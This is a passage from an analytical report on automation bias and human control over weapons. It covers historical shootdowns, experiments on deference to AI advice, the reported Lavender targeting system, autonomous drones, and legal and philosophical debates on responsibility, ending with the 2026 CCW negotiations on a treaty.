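The F-14 report probably began with a different mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment kept accepting replies from around the airport for almost 90 seconds because he had to move the area it covered by hand. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The ship's main combat system never recorded a military code from the airliner.

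The crew's error was therefore almost the opposite of automation bias, because they believed one another over the combat system, which was correct. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. Involving people in the decision only helps if they get the information they need, and the system did not show the altitude on the screens the captain was watching.

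The captain had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds, long enough to read a number, but his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, reasoning that the aircraft was heading for the ship, was not answering, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crowe and the defence secretary said nobody had been negligent, and the Navy disciplined no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

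The airliner's silence was weak evidence of an attack. Its pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, got none and fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the Tornado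 was 25 kilometres away.

Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to reconsider before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

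This was mode confusion, and the safeguard had helped to cause it. A summary of the military's investigation, however, said only that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

The next table separates what went wrong in the three shootdowns.

| | Airliner, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
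|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Large screens lacked altitude; IFF equipment did not follow the aircraft | Patriot's criteria for a missile also fitted a descending jet; the Tornado's IFF had failed without alerting its crew | Interference created a false missile track |
| Crew | Reported a descent that was not happening and did not check it | Fired at a track that Patriot would probably have reclassified if they had waited | Director forgot or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode |
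| Training | An inexperienced officer held the post meant to coordinate the ship's air defence | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, not to spot false alarms | Crews practised set drills more than judgement |
| Procedure | Standing guidance labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy | The battery lacked one set of IFF codes and a direct link to its headquarters | An order to get ready also worked as an order to fire |

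The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria were too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower. The inquiry treated the crew's decision as one of many events that led to the shootdown, and US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

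### Why trusting the system was a poor rule

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, pointed out that real targets were rare in 2003. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

With those numbers, a worrying share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms would be false. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be false. Patriot's record was similar. It engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of those targets were friendly.

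The people who wrote the training could have worked this out, but a crew could not have done so from its own experience, because most batteries saw few alarms of any kind. The Defense Science Board thought crews had learned to trust the software because a heavy missile attack would require it, though they were not fighting that kind of war. It recommended giving operators more control.

The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage, and the board was confident that Patriot had stopped at least eight of them. A rule that made crews hesitate over every alarm might have spared the aircraft, but it might also have let a missile through.

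### Hawley's analysis of Patriot crews

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Patriot training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In a 1992 paper, he had applied research on people and automation to air defence in arguing that the Army should be cautious about using automatic mode. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

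Hawley mostly criticises the Army, which had taken one war's good results as proof that the system was reliable, then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Those crews learned to carry out fixed sequences of actions quickly, which got them certified but did not teach them to recognise a track that made no sense. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. Somebody is at the console, so the system formally meets the requirement for human control, but that person has no basis for overruling it.

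He recommends that crews assume the system can be wrong, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult, ambiguous cases. He also recommends that developers test the system with skilled operators while they can still change the design, rather than leaving most testing until the end.

The Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and crews still moved on before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

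Hawley is defending his own prediction, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both criticised the same habit of trust. He also goes further than his recommendations suggest, doubting that any amount of training can make people reliable at a job that requires them to watch an uneventful screen for hours and then understand a complicated situation within a minute. Bainbridge thought the same conditions impossible for the human monitor of an industrial plant.

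### The same mistake in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement had just attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second interceptor missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

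TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF equipment had failed several times on the voyage, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The ship's data link with other ships and aircraft was also faulty. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

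Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They still held him responsible, because the information available to the ship as a whole showed the decision was wrong. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing problems with Aegis, including an IFF software fault that also affected other ships.

In both this case and the Tornado's, the crew treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy when the cause was broken equipment. A display that distinguished "no reply" from "not working" would have given them better evidence without taking any of their time.

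### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

In many military systems, software now proposes the target and a person decides whether to fire. That person may have longer to think when there is no incoming missile, but automation bias can still lead them to approve a target without checking it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others read that the testing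 and training were still in progress.

People changed their answers in 23% of all rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to change. Random advice should disagree about half the time, so people may have changed their answers in up to 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in who deferred to the AI. They estimated that people who knew the least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time, those who knew somewhat more 25%, and those who knew the most 16%. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The differences are modest, though, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable rests on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI knowledge.

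People in the experiment showed no general preference for machines. They followed the human adviser slightly more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in training.

Changing an answer is also not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone that unsure has good reason to take advice. Trained operators should do better, and they would know something about their adviser's record.

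Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In the first experiment, each of the 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight aerial images, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say how it had been marked. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

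The robot's opinions were random, though participants did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were correct in 72.1% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%.

These figures imply that people abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their incorrect ones. They did not follow the robot blindly, since they were less willing to give up correct answers than incorrect ones, but they gave up so many correct answers that their accuracy fell almost to chance.

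"Overtrust" may still be a little strong. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and assumes the robot is equally good, has no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagree, and could reasonably reverse half the time. The participants reversed 58% of the time, which is only slightly more. Their error was to assume that the robot was competent, and nothing in the experiment let them find out that it was not. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen.

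Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting, where analysts can look again, ask for more intelligence or consult a colleague. Their result applies best when a person cannot check the advice.

People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand right and wrong, and none said they had followed it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some still considered it useful for intelligence, but using software to label somebody an enemy already settles much of the moral question. Advice can also influence people who say they distrust it.

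### Lavender

The best-known claim about approving targets too quickly concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that Lavender had used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The officers said they often checked only that the target was a man.

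The Israeli military denied this, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders would need the military's records to establish how long those examinations took.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 people in an hour and would still be in the loop by any formal definition. If the reported accuracy was right, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes, and confirming that a target was male would catch very few of them.

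The time pressure here also differs from that on the Vincennes. The missile's speed limits a Patriot crew to a minute, but an officer reviewing a list of names has 20 seconds because someone wants the list finished. Commanders could allow 20 minutes instead, though they would then strike fewer targets or need more officers.

### When people are too slow

The argument for automatic fire is strongest where the calculation earlier in this section shows that operators have no time for judgement. Requiring a person's approval would then amount to having no defence. Despite his criticisms, Hawley supports automatic operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles arriving together. He adds that a crew can supervise too closely, intervening so often that the system cannot keep up with the attack.

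Caution has also led to deaths. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The ship never fired in its own defence. U.S. Department of Defense investigators listed the attack among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes a year later.

The choice is easier if people make their judgement before the attack, when they have hours instead of seconds to think. A crew can limit automatic fire to objects that no friendly aircraft could resemble, such as anything above a certain speed on a steep downward path, and keep everything else semi-automatic. The Aegis rule about very high, very fast aircraft was of this kind, although it only applied a label. But people have to anticipate what might fly past, and they can set the limits too loosely. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were too broad and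 did not account for a case like a descending Tornado with a broken transponder.

The stakes also depend on the target. A gun that destroys incoming missiles over open sea endangers few people if it fires by mistake. The same degree of automation is much harder to justify in a weapon aimed at vehicles or people on the ground.

### Drones that lose their link

Small attack drones raise the problem in a new form. In Ukraine, pilots steer many of them by live video, and often lose the signal in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone drops below the horizon. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way, with or without a link.

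By 2025 this technology was well past the experimental stage. That July, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this type. In March, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had reported that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These estimates don't come from a controlled trial, but they explain why armies want the technology.

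Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it used against Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 lost their signal and used AI to complete their missions along pre-planned routes. The service was describing its own success and did not say how many drones did this.

A drone that follows a target the pilot has marked is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive, because a person chose the target. But if the pilot loses the link to the drone, they can no longer change their mind and steer it away. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time, a soldier may raise their hands, a civilian car may pull up alongside the target, or the software may switch its lock from one vehicle to another.

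A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone keeps the pilot in control and cannot be jammed by radio, though it adds weight and can snag. For a drone without a cable, the designer has to decide in advance what it should do if the radio link fails before the pilot has marked a target. It can crash, fly home or look for a target by itself. Only the last option makes it an autonomous weapon, and a software update may be enough to switch from one option to another.

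## Who is responsible when a partly autonomous weapon does unlawful harm

Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy tanks in an area of nine square kilometres. Jamming cuts its radio link after ten minutes, and the drone carries on searching by itself, as its designers intended. It then mistakes a lorry carrying a long steel pipe for a tank and attacks it, killing the driver and two passengers.

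A commander ordered the drone launch, an operator carried it out, a company wrote the software, and a state owned the weapon. Any of them might be responsible for the deaths. The law sets different conditions for each, but the fact that nobody expected the mistake matters in every case.

### Operators

Intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted "would follow" to mean near certainty. The drone's operator meant to destroy a tank and did not know about the lorry. Under the statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent.

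Some courts accept less. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people. His forces had fired from so far away that the rockets could land about a kilometre off target, and the tribunal treated the use of such a weapon against a crowded city as part of the evidence that he had deliberately attacked civilians. An operator who sent the drone over a busy road, knowing that it often confused lorries with tanks, would be in a similar position. The drone's autonomy protects the operator mainly when the drone has worked well before and the mistake is unexpected.

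Soldiers who make mistakes with ordinary weapons can also escape conviction. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

National military law often punishes negligence too, so the drone's operator could face a charge such as dereliction of duty for skipping a required check. The charge would have to concern the operator's conduct before the link failed, since they could not intervene afterwards.

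### Commanders

A commander who orders a strike needs much the same intent and knowledge as the operator to be guilty of a war crime. Command responsibility covers a failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under the commander's effective control. A drone has no intent and so cannot commit a crime, and if the operator has not committed one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

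Commanders may still know a good deal about the risk. Suppose each drone attacks one target, and one drone in 200 misidentifies its target. A commander who approves a single launch takes a 0.5% risk of a wrongful strike, which is far too low to say the commander knows one will happen. Over 400 launches, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. Over 2,000 launches, it is more than 99.99%. A commander who approves that many launches knows that drones will hit the wrong targets, though not when or where.

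It is unclear whether a commander who knows that a drone will sometimes kill civilians is guilty when it does. Artillery also kills civilians in almost any long campaign, and the law allows this if the attackers take feasible precautions and do not expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The case against the commander is stronger once reports show that the drone mistakes lorries with long loads for tanks, because a commander who kept sending it over the same road could hardly claim that another death was unexpected.

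### Developers

International criminal law rarely reaches the people who write a weapon's software. They may have finished their work years before the war began, and under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime is liable only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who deliberately programmed a drone to attack civilians could be guilty, but one who trained it on too few pictures of lorries would not be.

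A civil claim against the manufacturer would not have to prove intent, but American law makes such claims hard to win. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects under three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
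- The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An unexpected failure helps a contractor's defence, because the contractor cannot warn about a mistake it did not foresee. The defence may be weaker on the specifications. If the government asked only for a drone that recognises tanks, and let the company decide how it would do so, a court might find that the government never approved the design that failed.

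Civilians harmed in combat face a further obstacle, because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. Families of people killed on the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down sued the United States and the companies that had built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeal court dismissed the claims against both on this ground, so no court decided whether Aegis was defective.

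### States

A state has fewer ways to avoid responsibility. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so it is responsible for the decision to launch the drone, generally even if no one in the government intended the deaths.

The state can argue, however, that nobody broke a rule. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but not to succeed every time. If the army had tested the drone thoroughly and had good intelligence that only military vehicles used the area, the state would call the deaths an accident. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law.

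Even when a state is responsible, state immunity usually prevents victims from suing a foreign government over what its armed forces did in a war, so their own government has to bring the claim. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. The families had waited more than seven years, and the court never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful.

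### The argument for a responsibility gap

These obstacles might mean only that the law needs updating. Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn, arguing that their makers and operators can no longer predict or control them well enough to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, the argument runs roughly as follows:

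1. People deserve blame only for outcomes that they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody can foresee or control whom a sufficiently autonomous weapon will attack.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a weapon kills the wrong people, nobody deserves blame.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody deserves blame for its wrongful killings.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

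Sparrow compares the programmers of such a weapon to parents, who are not to blame for what their children do after the children leave their care. For premise 3, he argues that blame involves the possibility of punishment, and that a machine cannot suffer. For premise 5, he argues that respect for the people killed in a war requires somebody to answer for their deaths.

Sparrow was thinking of future machines that choose targets for reasons of their own. The drone in the example only compares shapes with a stored profile, so premise 2 is harder to defend in its case.

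### Replies to the argument

Johannes Himmelreich rejects premise 2 in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm because they decide whether to deploy it. If the commander had kept the drone on the ground, the people in the lorry would have lived. The commander may be unable to predict whom the weapon will hit, but the same is true of someone who drops bricks from a roof, and that person deserves blame if a brick kills a passer-by.

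The comparison works because dropping bricks is unreasonable. But launching the drone may have been justified if the commander had good evidence that it rarely made mistakes and that the area was clear of civilians. In that case, blaming the commander for bad luck seems unfair. Even if Himmelreich is right about control, there may still be some deaths for which nobody deserves blame.

Another reply is to divide the blame among several people, as Marcus Schulzke proposed in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). For example, a general may have approved a loose target profile, an engineer may have tested the software only in clear weather, and an operator may have ignored a forecast of fog. This reply also denies premise 2, since together they had the foresight and control that each lacked alone. It fits failures such as the Patriot shootdowns well. But each person's share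 may be so small that nobody faces any consequences.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggested that a sufficiently senior person agree, before anyone used the weapon, to accept the blame for whatever it did. This denies premise 1, because the volunteer would deserve blame for outcomes they could neither foresee nor control. A general who signed such an agreement would have a strong reason to insist on thorough testing.

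Assigning responsibility by signed agreement makes good sense for compensation. British insurers already have to pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars, whether or not anybody was at fault. It makes less sense for punishment, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. If officers were pressured to sign, the agreement could also make them a "moral crumple zone", meaning they would be blamed for failures they had little control over.

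In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the gap depends on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Besides blaming somebody, people can hold them responsible by demanding an explanation, an apology or a change in behaviour, and these demands do not all depend on foresight and control. So premise 1 may be true of blame but not of responsibility in general. Tigard thinks people can even direct some of these responses at a machine, which weakens premise 3. For example, an army can withdraw a drone that attacked a lorry, or retrain its software. Sparrow could reply that the families of the dead want more than this.

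In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, but they deny premise 5. They compare autonomous weapons to other engineered products, such as bridges, which people use even though a well-built one may occasionally fail without anyone being at fault. Regulators could set a maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons. Failures within that limit might be nobody's fault, but a higher rate would point to a fault in the weapon's design, manufacture or use. Simpson and Müller also require that the weapon distribute risk fairly, especially between soldiers and civilians.

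Suppose crewed aircraft kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks and autonomous drones kill four. Civilians in the area would have good reason to prefer the drones, even if nobody were to blame for some of the four deaths. But drones are cheap, so the army might carry out 300 attacks instead of 100. It would then kill 12 civilians instead of ten, even though each attack killed fewer on average.

For weapons like the drone, Himmelreich's reply is the strongest objection to the argument, because their commanders choose the place, the time and the type of target, and can ask for test results. Simpson and Müller have the better answer for the remaining cases, which are rare failures after a reasonable decision, provided that somebody measures the failure rate.

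### Tracking and tracing

Supporters of meaningful human control want to prevent gaps in responsibility instead of arguing about blame afterwards. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the term in 2013, but people used it for years without an agreed definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

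A system, which here includes the people as well as the machine, meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons people have for and against what it does, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the machine acts differently. The table shows this test for the drone and for a Level 2 car that does not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed.

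| Machine | Reason to act differently | Does the machine respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | The vehicle is a lorry, not a tank | Usually |
| Drone | Civilians are standing next to the tank | No |
| Drone | The tank's crew is surrendering | No |
| Drone | The operator calls off the attack | Only while the link works |
| Level 2 car | The car ahead slows down | Yes |
| Level 2 car | A car has stopped in the lane ahead | No |
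| Level 2 car | The driver brakes | Yes |

People can make up for some of these failures. A commander who sends the drone only where there are no civilians has responded in advance to the reason not to harm them, but nobody can ensure in advance that a crew won't surrender. An attentive driver can likewise brake when the car fails to. If the driver has stopped watching, neither the driver nor the machine responds to the stopped car, and tracking fails.

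The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its likely effects, as well as the fact that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

The drone's operator may know how to set a search area but not how the software recognises a tank. Its engineers may know that the software relies heavily on the shape of the gun barrel, but not that the army plans to use the drone near a pipeline under construction. A commander who heard from both could meet the condition. A one-sentence warning in a briefing that the drone may mistake long loads for gun barrels might be enough.

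The driver of the Level 2 car usually knows that a court may hold them responsible, but may not know about the system's restriction involving stationary vehicles, which Ford's BlueCruise manual did not mention. The engineers knew about it and could foresee the result. If they also understood that they might have to answer for a crash, the car would meet the tracing condition through the company, even though a court would look first to the driver.

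Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic gun that can fire only at fast, low objects over open sea may satisfy both, while an officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds may satisfy neither. A weakness is that both conditions are matters of degree and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no minimum, so an army would still have to decide how much a commander must understand.

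### The American and Red Cross standards

The US Department of Defense's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Department avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States told the Geneva negotiators in 2018 that the appropriate level differs between weapons and situations, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

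The 2023 wording may not last, because President Trump ordered an update that was due by early September 2026. Other changes in 2026 also suggest that the department is more interested in autonomy. On 27 February, it rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to allow its products in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls this a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That slightly overstates the case, since the directive never banned autonomous weapons, and the department can reject a supplier's terms while keeping its own rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

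The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, wants binding limits. The table compares the directive with the treaty provisions the ICRC proposes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

| | US directive (2023) | Red Cross proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Human judgement and control, with specific measures |
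| Autonomous weapons that target people | Possible after review by senior officials | Banned |
| Objects they may attack | Any lawful target | Only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |
| Legal status | Department policy, which the department can change | Binding treaty |

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because it might kill civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. Its limit on objects addresses targets that, unlike tanks, can change status. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a drone finds it.

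The drone in the example would have complied with the limit on objects, because the army sent it to attack tanks, but it would still have killed the people in the lorry. The limit makes such mistakes less likely but does not eliminate them.

The United States has argued that states understand "human control" differently and that existing law does not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A flexible standard can cover everything from a ship's gun to a swarm of drones, but it is also hard to breach. After a wrongful strike, a commander can say the level of judgment was appropriate, and an investigator has no minimum to compare it with.

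### What the Geneva text says about human control

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

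The elements cover any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results and without intervention by its operator, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair explained that personnel who choose a particular formation have chosen the targets themselves, but that if they choose only a category and the system decides which objects to attack, the system falls within the definition (United Nations transcript). The drone in the example was looking for any tank, so it is covered, while one sent after a particular column of tanks might not be. The American directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way.

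EJIL: Talk! warns that the definition is vague about networks. A sensor may spot a target, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. That would also make it harder to trace responsibility, because nobody could know in advance whose understanding of the system would matter.

An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure it through measures including these:

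- People in a responsible chain of command assess whether an attack is legal.
- They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

These measures mostly apply before launch, when people have time to think. They would have required the army to ask whether lorries used the road, but would not have required the drone to keep its radio link, since a self-deactivation mechanism could have satisfied them.

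The draft also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which is Sparrow's premise 3. This rules out blaming the drone but does not identify a person to blame instead.

By August, the negotiators had dropped the limit to military objects. In the final week, they changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to attach "human" to both nouns, since software can also exercise control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control.

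Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) accuses Russia and the United States of weakening the report, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

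### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members then had to decide what to do with the text. Their review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether the result is binding.

Every decision under the convention requires consensus, so a single state can block it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported, was weakened. By 2 a.m. on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions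 had been removed.

Countries other than Russia also resisted binding rules. Stanciuc reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were resisting too. France suggested a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

Support for a treaty is broad, but the counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, including some outside the convention. Only 76 had backed negotiations based on the experts' text. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, or 55% of its membership, but a majority has little effect under a consensus rule. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries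 voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, but such a vote does not commit a government to a treaty.

Supporters say the existing laws of war were not written for targeting decisions made by machines. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that accountability requires meaningful human control. Austria wants common rules because it fears that countries will otherwise interpret the law differently. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons designed to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

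Russia replies that existing law already applies in full, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States favours voluntary norms. When it voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of a path towards a "global governance" regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

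As Russia argues, the law of armed conflict still applies when software chooses the target. But most of that law depends on what people intended, knew or could feasibly have checked, and those are the hardest things to establish when a weapon is autonomous. A treaty that limited how long and over what area a weapon could search unsupervised would give investigators something simpler to prove. If the limit were 20 minutes and a drone searched unsupervised for two hours, the state would be in breach whatever anyone had expected the drone to do. Convicting an individual would still require a criminal law that covered the breach.

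Løvold argues that states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most of the world's countries joined the resulting treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.
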